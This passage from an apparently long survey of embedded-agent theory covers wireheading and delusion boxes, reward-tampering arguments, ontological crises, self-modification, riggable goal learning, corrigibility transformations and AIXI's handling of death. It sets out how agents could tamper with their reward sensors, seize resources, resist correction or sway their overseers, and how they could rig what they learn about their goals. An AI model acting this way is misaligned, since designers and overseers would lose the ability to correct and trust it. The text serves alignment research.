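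Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for two other agents. One wants its observations to show, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal. The other wants to predict its next observation correctly, and the box can make its observations very predictable. They argue that a fourth agent, which prefers histories it considered improbable, will not consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. But they don't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities, so a better method of induction alone would not keep an agent away from the box.

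*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning (2016)* makes the function $d$ part of the environment. In its model the agent sees a reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any tampering and $s$ is the state of the environment. Taping a picture to the sensor changes $s$ and therefore $d_s$. Tampering is then an ordinary consequence of an action, as it would be for an embedded agent.

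### Hibbard's model-based utility

Hibbard's remedy has two steps: the agent learns a model of the environment from its history, and then it calculates utility from the state of the model. His formula for the utility of a history is the inner sum of the world-based formula above, except that the agent uses only the most probable model, $q$:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

He tests it on a small world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. $s$ becomes true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it scores 1 when it guesses $r$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't. It also has a delusion box, which lets it switch off its view and choose what it sees instead.

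Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model won't use the box. To guess $r$, the agent must keep track of the pattern, which has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. If it stops observing, the chance that the pattern is still unbroken falls to about half after 69 steps. The agent doesn't value observations in themselves, but it needs them to guess well.

Hibbard points out that this reason disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned that world perfectly, because it gains nothing from further observation. He presents the result as a demonstration by example, not a proof for a broad class of agents. The agent's actions don't affect the three variables in his example, so the example also doesn't show what happens when the agent could change the thing it values.

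The designers also have to write down the goal before the agent has a model. In Hibbard's method, they specify "the variable that isn't observed", and the agent looks for a match in whatever model it learns. The search fails if the model has no such variable or has two. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work if the designers know nothing about the agent's world. But he argues that a reward-based design needs prior knowledge too, because it assumes that rewards from the environment will accurately reflect what the agent should be doing.

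Hibbard's agent keeps only its most probable model, so in the sealed room it would act as though the left button were certain to work, based on only one bit.

### Proximal and distal hypotheses about reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) ask whether a very capable reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to maximise a reward signal, would ever give serious weight to something like hypothesis P. Cohen explains their argument with an example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera reads. Both fit all the past data, but the agent can test them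 by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The proximal hypothesis will predict the resulting reward correctly, and the agent will then try to control what the camera reads.

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of a test.
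3. It doesn't start out considering the distal hypothesis far more probable than the proximal one.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. The agent's actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents in a contest it can win.

The last two assumptions make tampering dangerous. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a meddling human or something else damages the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

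The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, as the lamp calculation shows. If P takes $k$ more bits to describe than D, the odds against it are $2^k$ to 1, and the test is worthwhile only with more than $4 \times 2^k$ cycles left. For 20 extra bits that is about 4.2 million cycles, or seven weeks at one cycle per second. For 100 bits it is about $5 \times 10^{30}$ cycles, so in practice the agent would never run the test. Cohen gives chess as a case where the assumption fails, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory in which the game runs on a computer on Earth that someone could tamper with. But an agent that already has to model computers and cameras for its work needs few extra bits for the proximal hypothesis.

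One interviewer suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the correction button". He doesn't rule out that such tricks could make the proximal hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore. He also accepts that an agent that cares only about its next few rewards might not find testing worthwhile, which would make the fourth assumption false.

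The interviewers also raise an objection from Alex Turner and others, that reward isn't something a trained agent receives or wants. On this view, the training process uses reward to select among possible agents, much as a breeder selects dogs that need not know the breeder's criteria. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to treat some of its observations, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. Cohen calls these observations reward, and the agent can interfere with them. This is a good answer for agents that must work out their goals as they go, but it doesn't show that a system trained for a fixed task would be such an agent.

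*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* connects the argument to the agent's boundary. Reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, where no action can affect it. But for a real general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the environment.

### Diamonds and corridors

Soares rejects goals about observations for a similar reason. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces could put a photograph in front of its camera. But goals about the world raise the problem he calls ontology identification, which is how to find the things a goal refers to in a model that describes the world in other terms.

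Soares gives the example of an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Its score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. This goal is more precise than most human goals. But the agent's model of the world may be any program that predicts its percepts, and nothing in the program need be labeled "carbon". If the program is accurate, some pattern in it should correspond to atoms, but someone has to specify which pattern. If the program uses quantum mechanics, the correspondence may be complicated and full of borderline cases. Soares considers the problem open.

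The same problem can arise while an agent is running. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has a goal about the motion of atoms and then replaces its classical model of physics with a quantum one. The new model is better, but the agent's utility function is still defined on the old one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the function when both models have a finite number of hidden states. The agent looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find $\phi$, the agent also looks for a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. It chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for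 the other as well as possible. If $T^x$ holds a model's probabilities for moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ holds its probabilities for what the agent will sense in each state, the agent minimises

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the states. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

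De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the maps ten times, each time from a random starting point. In the best result, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, and the middle square maps to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about a half. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

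This test is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Suppose its goal had been the second square from the left, which looks just like the third. With the same map, the second square of the new corridor would have a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503. It is not clear that someone who wanted to stand on the second square should be half satisfied with the third. The method also compares only the structure of the two models, so if two lamps look and behave the same, it can't determine which of them the old goal was about.

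De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, so it doesn't cover a robot that gets a new camera.

### Can the agent find itself in its model?

A utility function about the world does not by itself solve the agent's problem of modelling itself. Even if the function scores a model of the whole world, including the robot, the robot may not be able to find itself in that model and see what each plan would do to it.

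This is partly right. Suppose the robot can see its own arm through a camera and has learned that the arm presses the button. Its model then predicts that if an anvil falls on the arm, nobody will press the button and the lamp will stay off. A robot that values the lamp being lit will therefore avoid the anvil, even without a concept of "me".

But this depends on the agent's model, and changing the utility function doesn't change which models the agent can consider. If we give AIXI a utility function about lamps but keep its hypotheses the same, it will still plan as though nothing could change the rule that chooses its later actions, not even an anvil dropped on its memory chips.

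We could instead give the robot hypotheses that describe whole worlds, with the robot and its decisions inside them. It would then need a bridge hypothesis to locate itself in each world. Soares asks how to locate an agent within an environment and how to identify the actions it could have taken. In a deterministic model, the robot takes one particular action, and it isn't clear what "would happen" if it took another.

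What the robot needs to find out depends on its goal. A robot that wants as many lit lamps as possible can score any complete world history without knowing which motors its choice will move, but it still has to know this before it can choose a button. A robot that wants "my lamp" lit can't score even a complete history until it knows which lamp is its own.

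## What if the agent's goals depend on its later beliefs?

So far the robot's utility function has stayed fixed while the robot planned. But an embedded robot stores its beliefs and utility function in memory chips, and its actions can change their contents. Some plans would therefore change the robot's beliefs or goal, and the robot needs a way to compare these plans with ones that wouldn't.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.3 to the lamp being lit, and the button is broken, so it can't do anything about the lamp. It can read its sensor, which is right nine times in ten. It can write 0.9 over the 0.3 in its memory. Or it can replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome a score of 1. Here are three ways to score these plans:

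| What the robot scores | Read the sensor | Set the memory to 0.9 | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the lamp is lit, by its present beliefs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The probability it expects to give later to the lamp being lit | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| How well it expects the outcome to satisfy its later goal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Only a robot that scores its later beliefs prefers to change its memory, and only one that scores by its later goal prefers to replace the goal. A robot that uses its present beliefs and goal is indifferent between the plans only because the button is broken. If the button works, the robot can read the sensor and press the button when the reading is "dark". The lamp is then lit whenever the sensor is right, which happens with probability 0.9. If the robot instead sets its memory to 0.9, it will think the lamp is probably lit and leave the button alone,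 so the chance of a lit lamp stays at 0.3.

### Forecasting one's own beliefs

Reading the sensor always changes the robot's belief, but it doesn't change the average of the beliefs it might end up with. The reading will be "light" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, which would raise the robot's probability to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. It will be "dark" with probability 0.66, which would lower it to 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05. Weighted by how likely the readings are, the average is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3. The same holds for any proposition $A$ and any set of possible readings $e$, as long as exactly one of them will occur:

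$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e) = \sum_e P(A \text{ and } e) = P(A)$$

An agent that updates by Bayes's rule therefore can't expect a test to push its belief in a particular direction. If it expected to be more confident afterwards, it would already have reason to be more confident now.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, called Reflection. If $P_0$ is your probability now and $P_1$ is your probability later, it requires that

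$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r$$

The memory change is a counterexample to the principle that you should treat your later self as an expert. The robot can be certain that it will later give the lamp a probability of 0.9 and still be right to give it 0.3 now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects similar cases about people, such as a drug that makes its users almost certain they can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgment.

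Briggs proves that Reflection holds for an agent that is certain of two things: that it will update by Bayes's rule, and that the evidence it updates on will be true. (The proof also assumes that the agent knows its own present beliefs and that its possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover every case.) An agent without this certainty can use a corrected version:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

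$D_r$ is the average amount by which the agent expects $r$ to exceed the probability that its evidence supports. For the memory change, $r$ is 0.9 and $D_r$ is 0.6, so the corrected probability is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely either way. If he says "heads", your evidence supports a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for heads. Your later probability of 1 will be 0.05 too high, so you subtract a $D_r$ of 0.05.

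Van Fraassen defended Reflection by showing that anyone who violates it can be made to lose money. Before the memory change, the robot would sell someone a ticket for 30 cents that pays a dollar if the lamp is lit. Afterwards it would buy the ticket back for 90 cents, losing 60 cents whether or not the lamp is lit. Briggs argues that such a loss shows that the robot doubts its later self, not that its beliefs are inconsistent. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) also denies that rationality requires Reflection, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring about a change of belief that violates it. Maher's view fits the robot with a working button, which has no reason to distrust its credence of 0.3 but a good reason not to overwrite it.

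### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version, the agent chooses its next policy directly. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is less than 1.

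Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$ and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$. The paper compares three agents. A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have just after that step, so it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

The other two use their present utility function throughout:

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)$$

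When predicting the future, an ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, while a realistic agent knows that if it changes its policy, the new policy will choose the actions that follow.

For the lamp robot, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As before, a tended lamp is lit 80% of the time and an untended one stays out. The robot can keep its goal, or tend the lamp for one more step while switching to a utility function that is always 1. Suppose that after the switch it would stop tending the lamp, since every outcome would give it the same utility.

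| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general:

- For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always 1 is an optimal policy, because nothing can score higher.
- An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may make a disastrous one by accident, such as damaging its own circuits.
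- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function.

The proof for realistic agents goes one step at a time. Suppose a new policy would prescribe a worse action after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, adopting that policy would lower its expected utility, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same reasoning then applies to the policy it does adopt. The guarantee covers only histories the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy may still prescribe bad actions in situations the agent will never reach.

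Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself. But Everitt and colleagues point out that even ignorant agents have such a policy, along with optimal policies that do modify themselves. Their own result covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would change it. It also assumes that percepts and utilities depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on how it has modified itself. The second assumption fails in Soares's box-of-prizes example if switching to a slower program makes the agent overheat. The model has no separate action for editing beliefs. But if an edit would make the robot stop pressing the button, we can treat the edit as a change of policy, which a realistic robot would avoid.

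A realistic agent can still deceive itself in other ways. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a command for setting its utility to 1. A realistic agent won't use the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins, which would be a version of the delusion box.

A realistic agent also protects its goal when its designers have made a mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it will resist correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) further concludes that such an agent has a reason to influence the people who specify and enforce its goal, because they are part of its environment.

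### When the agent has to learn its goal

Designers who aren't sure what the goal should be could let the robot learn it. But if learning works by replacing $u_t$ with a new function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because by its present function the replacement would make things worse. The designers can avoid this by putting the learning inside the utility function. Let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to a candidate goal $R$ after a complete history $h$. The agent then maximises the expected value of

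$$U(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

$U$ never changes, so a realistic agent has no reason to replace it. But $U$ depends on what the agent will later believe about its goal, and the agent may be able to influence those beliefs.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent what career to choose and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child will score 10 if the goal is to be a banker and 1 if it is to be a doctor. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point under either goal:

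| | By the banker goal | By the doctor goal | By the goal the child will have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better according to both goals, but the child asks the mother because it judges each plan by the goal that plan would give it.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change the goal it expects to learn. A process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the average

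$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. This average is a mixture of goals, and the condition does for goals what the expected-posterior identity does for beliefs: whatever the agent does next, the mixture it expects to have later equals the one it has now. The child's process fails, since asking the mother gives the banker goal for certain and asking the father gives the doctor goal.

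The paper proves that, unlike the child, an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to do worse by every candidate goal. Conversely, it proves that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the candidate goals would lead the agent to choose such a plan.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated in some ways. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. Whether or not it does, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win and a 50% chance of wanting black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

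Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed probability $P(R \mid \mu)$ for each goal in each possible environment $\mu$, and the agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child meets this condition if it knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because either parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". But the child can still influence it, because if the parents disagree, the choice of whom to ask determines the goal.

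The stronger condition only prevents the agent from steering its goal, so the designers still have to choose the right goal. The paper proves that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, perhaps one with a different set of environments. In the chess example, we could say that the coin has settled which colour the agent wants to win, and that the "reverse" option changes which colour it plays. The goal is then fixed, and the agent still chooses to lose.

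Designers can make any process uninfluenceable by defining the goal by what would have happened under a default policy. For example, if they tell the agent to pursue whatever goal people write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent could write the goal itself. If they instead specify the goal that people would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by interfering with the envelope.

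Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where each step lowers the score by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother. When the agents knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent with the default went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary agent walked to the mother first, although it already knew her answer, and scored 9.5. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. It stayed undecided so that it could take the money and expect half the banker's reward, for an expected score of 4.9. Measured by the doctor goal, it scored −0.1, while the agent with the default scored 0.9.

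The method requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including the default policy and what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can revise while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### What must the agent know about its own updating?

An agent that can predict how its goal will change still needs a rule for which version of the goal to use. Hibbard (2015) proposes an agent that learns to predict the value of its actions, taking into account how its model and utility function will develop. Such an agent could foresee that asking the mother will make it want to be a banker, but the rule would have to specify whether it should use that later goal or its present mixture of goals to decide whom to ask.

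The theorem about realistic agents also depends on choosing perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider a realistic agent whose initial plan may fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$. If a change it makes to itself will cost $\delta$ from step $t$ on, the agent discounts that loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when it plans at step 1. It may therefore accept any loss up to

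$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

until it has lost everything. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the limit on the expected loss reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67.

Mistakes in the agent's knowledge do less harm. If it chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 0.2, however long it runs. If its predictions are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. The growing loss matters mainly to someone who cares about step 67 as much as step 1. The designers may care about both equally even if they gave the agent a discount to make planning easier.

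An agent also has to know what evidence it has received. Suppose the sensor reports "light" if the lamp is lit and sends nothing if it is out, and the robot doesn't notice when nothing arrives. The robot's probability that the lamp is lit then rises to 1 if it is lit and stays at 0.3 if it is out, so the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the robot noticed that nothing had arrived, it would lower its probability to 0, and the average would be 0.3 again.

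Some philosophers, called externalists, think we can't always tell what our evidence is. *Updating for Externalists* reports an argument that if they are right, agents who follow Bayes's rule could design experiments guaranteed to make them more confident of a claim, whether or not it is true. The paper concludes that externalists should reject the rule and proposes a different one. For the lamp robot, the argument would mean that a biased test could have the same effect as a memory change, without any tampering.

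Everitt and colleagues also keep the agent's method of forming beliefs fixed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) studies agents that can change which hypotheses they consider, how they update their beliefs, and which changes to themselves they accept. It argues that changes that improve expected performance can also make an agent less able to learn from later corrections. A realistic agent that foresaw this would count it as a disadvantage, but only if it expected the learning to serve its present goal. It would have no such reason to preserve its ability to learn that the goal itself was wrong.

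### Goals that accept correction

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to make an agent accept changes to its goal. The agent first gets the option to refuse any update without penalty. Its new goal is then to maximize only the reward for its next action. That reward is the value the agent predicts the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

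Suppose the lamp robot expects 8 from tending the lamp and refusing updates, 7.5 from first disabling the channel that carries them, and 3 from tending the lamp and accepting an update. Under its original goal, it refuses updates. If the designers remove that option, it disables the channel. With Hudson's goal and a bonus of 0.1, tending the lamp scores 8 if the robot refuses updates and 8.1 if it accepts them, while disabling the channel scores at most 7.6, so the robot tends the lamp and accepts updates.

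Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce the agent's performance before people request an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same consequences whatever goal leads the agent to choose it. If disabling the channel had no downside for the robot, the robot would have no reason to avoid it, so the designers must make sure that blocking updates has some downside.

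The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so nothing the action does to its memory or goal can raise that reward. This removes the incentive to tamper, even if training has mistakenly taught the agent to value the reward itself. Hudson also proves that when an agent has enough ways to alter its goal, the only goals safe against this mistake are those that score the present state and action rather than the outcome. A lamp robot built this way chooses the action it predicts will keep the lamp lit, but its utility function scores that prediction rather than whether the lamp stays lit. If its memory already contains a false probability of 0.9, the robot will still act on it.

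## How does an agent value worlds in which it is damaged or destroyed?

Overwriting a memory leaves the robot running, even if it then acts on a false belief. Other actions could stop it for good, such as pressing a button that lights the lamp permanently but burns out the robot. To decide whether to press it, the robot needs a probability that its percepts will end and a value for what happens if they do.

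### The anvil argument

Suppose a machine that approximates AIXI is in a room with an anvil. Like AIXI, it plans as though nothing could change the rule that chooses its actions, so it might drop the anvil on itself to see what happens. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger considers what such a machine would expect to see after the anvil falls. If all its experience comes from a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has learned about its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone.

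The defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue replies that we can train the machine to avoid danger. We could lower its reward slightly whenever it starts to lift the anvil. We could also make small, safe changes to its hardware, such as slowing its right arm by holding a magnet to a fuse, until it has an accurate model of its own body.

Bensinger objects that the machine would learn what its trainers consider deadly, so it would have no reason to avoid a threat they wouldn't notice. Small punishments also don't teach it to fear losing all future reward. If it suspects a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, jumping to find out may be rational. It may also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there.

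Another, broader limit of training is that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it never takes, according to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Its trainers can't let it practise the fatal action, so it has to extrapolate from safer ones, and its prior determines how.

The defender also suggests adding hypotheses in which the percepts end, using either a "death" symbol or programs that halt. Bensinger answers that a program with such an ending will always be longer than some program that matches the same past and continues, so an agent that has never experienced death would not expect it.

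But AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that print a finite number of percepts and then run forever without printing another. Bensinger is right that many programs would keep printing after the anvil falls, but they won't always be shorter than the ones that stop. Suppose a program simulates the building and finds each percept by searching for the next pulse from the robot's sensor. After the anvil falls there are no more pulses, so the search never ends. A program that printed "dark" instead would need an additional rule.

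The lengths of AIXI's programs can decide what it does. Suppose AIXI earns 0.8 per cycle by tending the lamp and considers two programs. One predicts that dropping the anvil will end its percepts, and the other predicts a reward of 1 in every later cycle. If the first has probability $p$ and an ending is worth 0, dropping the anvil is worth $1-p$ per cycle, so AIXI leaves it alone if $p > 0.2$. If the first program is one bit longer than the second, $p$ is 1/3 and AIXI leaves the anvil alone. If it is three bits longer, $p$ is 1/9 and AIXI drops the anvil. AIXI can therefore avoid destroying itself without any concept of itself, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

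### Death as missing probability

When some hypotheses go silent, the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible next percepts add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's probability of dying. For a hypothesis $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, this is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)$$

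This quantity is the semimeasure loss. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may add up to less than one. We can't remove the loss by keeping only the programs that never stop producing output, because identifying them all is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Martin and colleagues prove that a policy has the same value to a reward maximiser whether the agent's percepts can end or the agent instead enters a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 follows from defining value as a sum of rewards, because a history that ends adds no more terms to the sum.

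They also prove that surviving danger makes AIXI more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts with even odds between a harmless button and one that kills it half the time. If it survives ten presses, it puts the odds that the button is harmless at 1,024 to 1, even if the button is deadly. Only its death would be evidence that the button is deadly, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Over time, its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes falls to zero.

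This is still a correct use of Bayes's rule. Suppose 2,048 robots each press their button ten times, and half of the buttons are deadly. All 1,024 robots with harmless buttons survive, along with, on average, one of the others, so the survivors' confidence is justified overall. But the robot that survived by luck is badly mistaken about its button and will press it again.

AIXI learns nothing of this kind about dangers it avoids. In another of the paper's examples, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, the hypotheses "the cliff is deadly" and "the cliff is harmless" predict the same percepts, so their relative odds never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will keep living, but not that it would survive the jump.

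### The perilous environment

Because death is worth 0, an agent's attitude to it depends on how its other rewards compare with 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never chooses certain immediate death. If every reward is negative, it chooses death whenever it can.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a less certain danger, which they call the perilous environment. In each cycle the agent takes action 1, which safely pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at time $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth

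$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 1 = 1$$

An agent that always chooses action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of surviving to collect its reward at time $t$, so this policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

The agent therefore plays safe. Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. The two values become

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times (-2) = -2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} \times (-1) = -\frac{1}{3}$$

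The agent now prefers action 2, because dying spares it further losses.

For an agent that can't die, the same change wouldn't affect which policy is best. It gets a reward in every cycle, and the weights $2^{-t}$ add up to 1, so subtracting 3 from each reward lowers the value of every policy by 3. If action 2 were harmless, the values would go from 1 and 2 to −2 and −1, and action 2 would be better both times. A mortal agent loses the 3 only in cycles when it is alive. Its expected discounted time alive is 1 if it always chooses action 1 and 1/3 if it always chooses action 2, so the first policy's value falls by 3 and the second's by only 1.

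The ranking can flip even if every reward stays positive. Subtracting $c$ from the rewards gives values of $1-c$ and $(2-c)/3$, which are equal when $c$ is 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, but the values are 0.4 and about 0.47, so the agent takes the risk. Designers can shift the rewards without changing the ranking if they give death an explicit reward and shift that too. If the reward for being dead is −3 in each cycle, always choosing action 2 has a value of $-1/3 - 3 \times 2/3 = -7/3$, which is again worse than −2.

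Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

### When the goal outlasts the agent

Suppose the lamp robot can light the lamp only by pressing a button that burns out the robot before its sensor can detect the light. If the robot gets a reward of 2 for reading "light" and 1 for reading "dark", it won't press the button, because staying on earns 1 per cycle and being off earns 0. If we subtract 2 from both rewards, it will press the button, but only because being off is better than earning −1 per cycle, so it would be just as willing to burn itself out without lighting the lamp.

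A robot that values the lamp itself presses the button under either scoring. It scores the whole course of events in the world, including the years after its last percept. Adding a constant to its utility in every cycle doesn't change its choices, because the world goes on for the same number of cycles whether or not the robot survives.

But semimeasure loss doesn't give this robot all it needs from its hypotheses. A program that stops producing output may give the right probability that the percepts will end without describing what happens to the lamp afterwards. The robot needs a model of the building that continues without the robot, and a way to find the lamp in that model.

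### Missing probability as ignorance

The probability missing from a hypothesis, called its semimeasure loss, need not represent the agent's death. A program might stop producing predictions because an anvil has hit the robot, or because the program is a poor model. The missing probability is the same in both cases. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death, and they propose treating the loss as ignorance.

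On their reading, a hypothesis with missing probability stands for a whole set of probability distributions. Each distribution assigns the missing part to possible continuations of the history in a different way, and the agent has no probabilities for which assignment is right. To value a policy, it uses the Choquet integral, an average that also works for probabilities that don't add up. If $u$ is the utility of a complete, infinite history and $\nu^\pi$ is the semimeasure over histories that results from following policy $\pi$, the integral is

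$$\int_0^\infty \nu^\pi(u \ge b)\, db + \int_{-\infty}^0 \left[\nu^\pi(u \ge b) - 1\right] db$$

Here $\nu^\pi(u \ge b)$ is the probability that utility is guaranteed to be at least $b$. If a hypothesis stops predicting further observations after some history, the probability lost there is included only if every possible continuation would give utility of at least $b$. The second integral matters only when utility can be negative.

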